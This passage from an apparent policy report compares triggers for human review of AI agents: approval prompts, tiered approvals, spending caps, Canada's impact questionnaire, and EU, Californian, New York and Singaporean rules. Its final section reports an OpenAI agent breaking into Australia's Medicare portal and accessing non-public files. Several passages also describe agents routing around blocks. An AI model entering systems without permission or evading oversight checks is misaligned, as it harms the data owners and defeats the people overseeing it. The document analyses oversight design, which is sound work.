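Fewer prompts did not improve the results, however. A second group, which saw only ten prompts because a model had approved the other actions, blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts and blocked only about 40%. Most had chosen "ask me" for nearly everything and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps fatigue hardly matters over 18 actions. A company that reduces the number of reviews should also check that the remaining ones catch more.

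### Tiers by reversibility and environment

Cloud providers recommend requiring approval only for the actions that matter most. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request should go to someone else or the system should fall back on a safe default.

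*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) also varies the tier by environment. Software companies usually try out changes in a development system, rehearse them in a staging system, then apply them to production, the live system customers use.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
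| Make a change | Automatic | Notice | Approval |
| Delete | Approval | Approval | Forbidden |

The environment an action affects is a good proxy for its impact, because the same deletion may be harmless in development and ruin a business in production. Software can also look up the environment instantly. It shouldn't rely on what the agent believes the environment to be, since one of the honest mistakes Anthropic describes is an agent treating a shared resource as if it were only for testing.

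Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is unclear how many reviews this table would trigger or how many mistakes it would catch. Because the tiers apply to each action separately, the design also sets budgets for spending and for the number of changes in a given time. A circuit breaker hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same thing.

### Plain spending caps

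The simplest budget in common use limits the agent's own running cost. Companies pay for AI models by the amount of text processed, so an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogued 63 confirmed overruns that users of 21 open-source agent projects had reported since 2023. The largest cost one user about $2,150. A Claude Code user lost $235 in four days.

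In the wider catalogue of 110 reports, which includes missing features and feature requests, the most common cause was an agent repeatedly retrying a failed step. Other causes were missing or incorrect cost information and agents that passed work to several helpers at once. Two people sorted the reports independently and agreed only moderately on the causes, so the ranking is approximate.

Khan found no case in which anything stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is partly a result of the method, since people rarely file complaints when a cap works. The catalogue shows that overruns keep happening in unrelated projects, but not how common they are.

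Many existing tools add up spending only after each call to the model, when the money is already spent. Khan instead reserves the most a call could cost before making it. In a test where several agents simultaneously checked a shared budget, spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three designs that handled simultaneous requests properly never exceeded it. However, Khan's default version sets aside four to six times what calls actually cost.

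| Question | Claude Code's automatic check | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | Listed types of dangerous action | The cost of running the agent |
| Against what baseline? | Often, what existed when the session began | Spending nothing |
| In what unit? | None; the check allows or blocks each action | US dollars or units of text |
| Added up across which actors? | None; only blocks count towards a total | One agent, or all those sharing the budget |
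| Over what period? | One session, for counting blocks | Usually a session or a month |
| Measured by whom? | A second AI model | The agent software or the model's provider |
| With what consequence? | The agent tries another way, and repeated blocks bring in the user | An alert, or refusal of further calls |

A spending cap has a clear unit and a running total, which Claude Code's check lacks, and nobody has to read hundreds of prompts to enforce it. It is a good defence against runaway loops but a poor measure of impact, because an agent can spend $200 on harmless retries, while a command that deletes a production database may cost only a few cents.

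## What triggers review in AI laws

Anthropic decides what Claude Code's automatic check blocks, and each company decides how much its agents may spend. Governments have also begun to set triggers for AI. Canada's government gives its own automated systems a numerical impact score. The European Union uses a list of sensitive purposes and the amount of computing used to train a model. California and New York define catastrophic harm by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. Singapore advises companies on which agent actions need human approval.

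### How Canada scores a system

Canada's rules come closest to measuring impact in general. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that federal departments use to make an administrative decision about a person, or an assessment that feeds into one. An administrative decision, such as whether to grant someone a benefit, is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using the software, the department must score its impact and publish the result. The directive does not cover private companies.

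The score comes from a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or how the department manages the risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score.

| Area | Risk questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
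| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Questions about data can add more points than questions about impact. Personal data is a reasonable warning sign, but the amount a system uses doesn't reliably show how serious its decisions are.

The mitigation answers add up to at most 77 points. If *R* is the raw score and *M* the mitigation score, then

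score = R, if M is below 61.6 (80% of 77)

score = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

The score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. The table shows the main requirements for each level in the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | None | May be automatic | None |
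| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | May be automatic | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | A person | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The deduction is all or nothing, so a single mitigation point can change a system's level. Suppose a system has a raw score of 96, or 57% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points it is at Level III, and a person must make every final decision. One more point lowers its score to 81.6, or 48%, which puts it at Level II, where the software may decide alone. Some mitigation, such as a good appeals process, reduces harm. But departments have also earned points for consulting colleagues and for recording which version of the software made each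 decision, and neither helps an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses.

The level also applies to the whole system, so the same rule covers a two-dollar correction and a refusal that leaves someone without an income. At Level III a person has to make the final decision in both cases, while at Level II the software may make it.

### Three points from a peer review

Canada's Employment Insurance program pays people who lose their jobs, and it recalculates benefits about 300,000 times a year because of new information. One of Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a one-time use of machine learning to work through a backlog of old claims. The software predicted whether recalculating each claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the department could close the claims where the software predicted no change. A later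 entry in the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes software that sorts claims in the same way.

The later system had a raw score of 30. Questions about data supplied 18 of those points. Another five came from answering "little to no impact" to five questions, because even that answer is worth a point. The department appears to have used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. The system therefore scored 23.8%, which put it at Level I, with no peer review or public notice.

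One question was whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The same official completed both forms and answered yes for the first system, which added three points, and no for the second. The table shows what would have happened to the second system if a yes had still been worth three points.

| Version of the answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Level |
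|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 30 | 29 | 30 (23.8%) | I |
| Under intense public scrutiny | 33 | 29 | 33 (26.2%) | II |
| Under scrutiny, with more mitigation | 33 | 37 | 28.05 (22.3%) | I |

The answer about scrutiny would by itself have required a peer review and a public notice, though the software would have treated claimants the same way. There may have been a good reason to change the answer, but the form didn't require an explanation.

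The first system reached Level II with a raw score of 27, so it got more review than the system with the higher score. If the percentage bands were the same at the time, the maximum score must have been below 108. Comparing scores from different versions requires knowing each version's scale.

Neither form had a question about how many decisions the software would make. For the first system, the department estimated that a claimant wrongly denied an increase would lose C$300 in the median case and C$900 on average. It rated the economic impact as little or none, which is arguably fair for one person. If the software made that mistake 1,000 times at the average loss, claimants would lose C$900,000, and the score would be the same. The current guidance suggests reassessing a system more often if it handles many cases, which helps but doesn't involve adding up the losses.

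### Who checks the answers

Canadian departments score their own systems. If they don't know the answer to a question, the current instructions are to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is hard to defend, because a department that knows less about its software can get a lower score. The residual-loss ledger for purchasing agents instead applied the highest plausible charge to unrecognised actions.

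Peer reviewers can correct this. GCcollab's *Complete the review checklist*, from a wiki for Canadian public servants, has peer reviewers check whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. But Level I systems don't get a peer review, so if a department wrongly scores a system at Level I, the reviewer most likely to notice the error never sees it. Checking a random sample of Level I systems would help catch these errors and take little work.

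Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024). That figure doesn't measure how many systems should have had one. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helped oversee the process, told Kaye that quality had improved but still varied. Departments didn't have to work with his team, and IT staff had often completed the early assessments without legal or policy experts. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, similarly notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutions' incentives and how they carry out the assessments.

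Publishing an assessment can help outsiders check how a tool works. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, told Kaye he was surprised to find a detailed analysis published with the assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. The analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history, country of origin and requests for medical information affected how the tool grouped applicants. Tao had asked for such analyses before with little success.

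The best test of the score would be to compare it with what happened afterwards. A November 2024 draft in GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive* would have required departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where officials overrode the software. With those records, an auditor could check whether Level III systems caused more problems than Level I systems. The draft would also have required public notice at Level I.

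### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists sensitive uses of AI in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The Act treats these uses as high-risk, so the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its name) must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

Article 6 exempts a listed system if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. "Significant" leaves as much room for argument here as it does in environmental law, but the Act narrows the exemption to four kinds of task:

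- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgment
- preparing for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A lender could therefore claim the exemption for software that checks whether a loan application includes every document, but probably not for software that predicts from the applicant's finances whether they will repay.

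The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must write down its reasons before selling the system. A national authority can ask for those reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This is self-assessment again, but the provider has to defend a category instead of a score. Officials can probably check a category more easily, because deciding whether software only sorts documents is simpler than deciding whether its impact should score 43 or 44 points.

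Nobody knows yet how well the EU AI Act's high-risk rules work. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reports that the EU adopted amendments in June 2026 that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* requires the European Commission to identify, by August 2027, systems for which it can limit the Act's requirements because product safety laws already give equivalent protection.

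### Counting the computation

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce any risks that could affect the whole EU market, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

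A developer can estimate the number before it starts. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

operations, so it exceeds the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens it would need 9 × 10^24 and stay below.

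The Act counts training computation cumulatively, so a developer can't stay below 10^25 just by dividing the training into two stages. Under the preamble, the total includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is exceptional and doesn't pose the risks in question, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. This resembles the European approach to environmental assessment, in which a size limit decides most cases and officials examine the exceptions.

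### Deaths, dollars and company size

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This includes affiliated companies' revenue, so a developer can't stay under the limit by moving income to a subsidiary.

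A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
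- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" could exclude damage spread across many companies. If agents running on one model caused $10 million of damage at each of 200 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but no single company's loss would come near the limit. A court might treat a shared fault in the model as one incident, but the law doesn't specify whether it should.

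New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people and defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train its most advanced models. This threshold was a running total, but of the company's spending rather than of what its models did. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced it with the $500 million revenue test and brought most of the other definitions into line with California's.

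Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither requires anyone to approve a model before its release.

| Question | Canada's questionnaire | EU computing threshold | California's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | Effects on rights, health, money and ecosystems, plus features of the project and its data | None directly; computation stands in for them | Deaths, serious injuries and property damage from listed causes |
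| Against what baseline? | None stated | No training | No material contribution by the model |
| In what unit? | Points | Floating-point operations | People and US dollars, with a separate limit for each |
| Added up across which actors? | None; each system stands alone | Everything that went into one model | None stated |
| Over what period? | None; the score stands until the next assessment | All training up to release | One incident |
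| Measured by whom? | The department | The developer, with the Commission checking | The developer |
| With what consequence? | Peer review, notice, human decisions or approval | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | The developer's published framework must address it |

### For and against computing power and revenue

Computing power has advantages as a trigger. The developer knows the figure before the model exists, whereas deaths and damage appear only after something has gone wrong. Computation is expensive, so the developer already keeps records of it, and the cloud company that supplied the chips may have records too. Staying just under the limit is also unattractive, because an AI developer that stops training early will usually have a worse model to sell. An English solar developer, by contrast, lost little by stopping at 49.9 MW.

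Revenue is even easier to check, because accountants audit it. A revenue threshold puts the heaviest duties on companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff, and leaves a university or a new company free to experiment.

The main objection to a computing threshold is that the relationship between computation and danger keeps changing. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2027 by one that took 5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Meanwhile, as chips got cheaper, many unremarkable models would exceed the threshold. The EU and California both have procedures for adjusting the figure, but someone has to notice in time that a change is needed. Developers can also improve a model after release by letting it work longer on each problem, which doesn't add to its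 training computation.

Revenue is less closely connected to danger. A developer with $450 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations without having to publish a framework in California, although it would still have to report critical incidents. Earning another $100 million would not change the risk from its model.

A more basic problem for an impact budget is that neither figure changes when an agent acts. The training computation of an agent's model is the same whether the agent reads a weather report or deletes a hospital's records. These thresholds are a reasonable way to decide which companies must prepare for serious harm, but some other test is needed to decide when an agent should stop and wait.

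### Singapore's approval points

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published by its regulator IMDA in January 2026, tries to do that. It is voluntary. It recommends that companies decide in advance where an agent must get a person's approval, and suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment
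- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's assigned work
- limits that users choose for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

Most of these triggers depend on the type of action, so software can apply them without estimating harm. A trigger for unusual behaviour needs a baseline, either a written description of the agent's job or a record of what it normally does. The baseline could be wrong, but a company can at least inspect it.

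The framework doesn't set the amounts or explain how to add up actions over time, so a user would still need a separate budget to catch a large action split into smaller ones.

### The Medicare breach

A real incident shows how differently these rules apply to the same event. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been compromised. The government didn't learn of the hack until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief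 executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure.

The table applies each rule to the breach as if it had covered Australia.

| Rule | Would it have been triggered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | No | It scores government decision software before use |
| EU list of high-risk uses | No | Breaking into a portal isn't the purpose of any listed system |
| EU computing threshold | Probably, but before the breach | It depends on how the developer trained the model |
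| California's catastrophic risk | No, judging by the known effects | The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | It was not yet in force, and its limits are similar |
| Singapore's checkpoints | Yes, if the portal was outside the agent's assigned work | Opening such a system calls for approval |

California's law includes unsupervised cyberattacks in its list of dangerous conduct, and the breach doesn't qualify only because it was too small. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents, but most of these involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which breaking into someone else's portal doesn't by itself amount to.

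The EU's duty to report serious incidents might not have applied either. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Access to some non-public files in Australia probably fits none of these.

A rule against entering systems without permission would be a better fix than lower limits on harm. The agent's software could have detected that the agent was entering a system without permission, and such a rule works before the damage occurs, with no estimate of deaths or dollars. Even a limit of $1 million might have missed the breach, and nobody could have known while it was happening that the effects would be minor.

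The same test would improve reporting. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese complained about months of silence. A 15-day or 72-hour deadline would have prevented that silence only if the breach had counted as reportable. If the law required a report whenever an agent entered someone else's system without permission, the deadline would have started when OpenAI discovered the breach, however small the damage.
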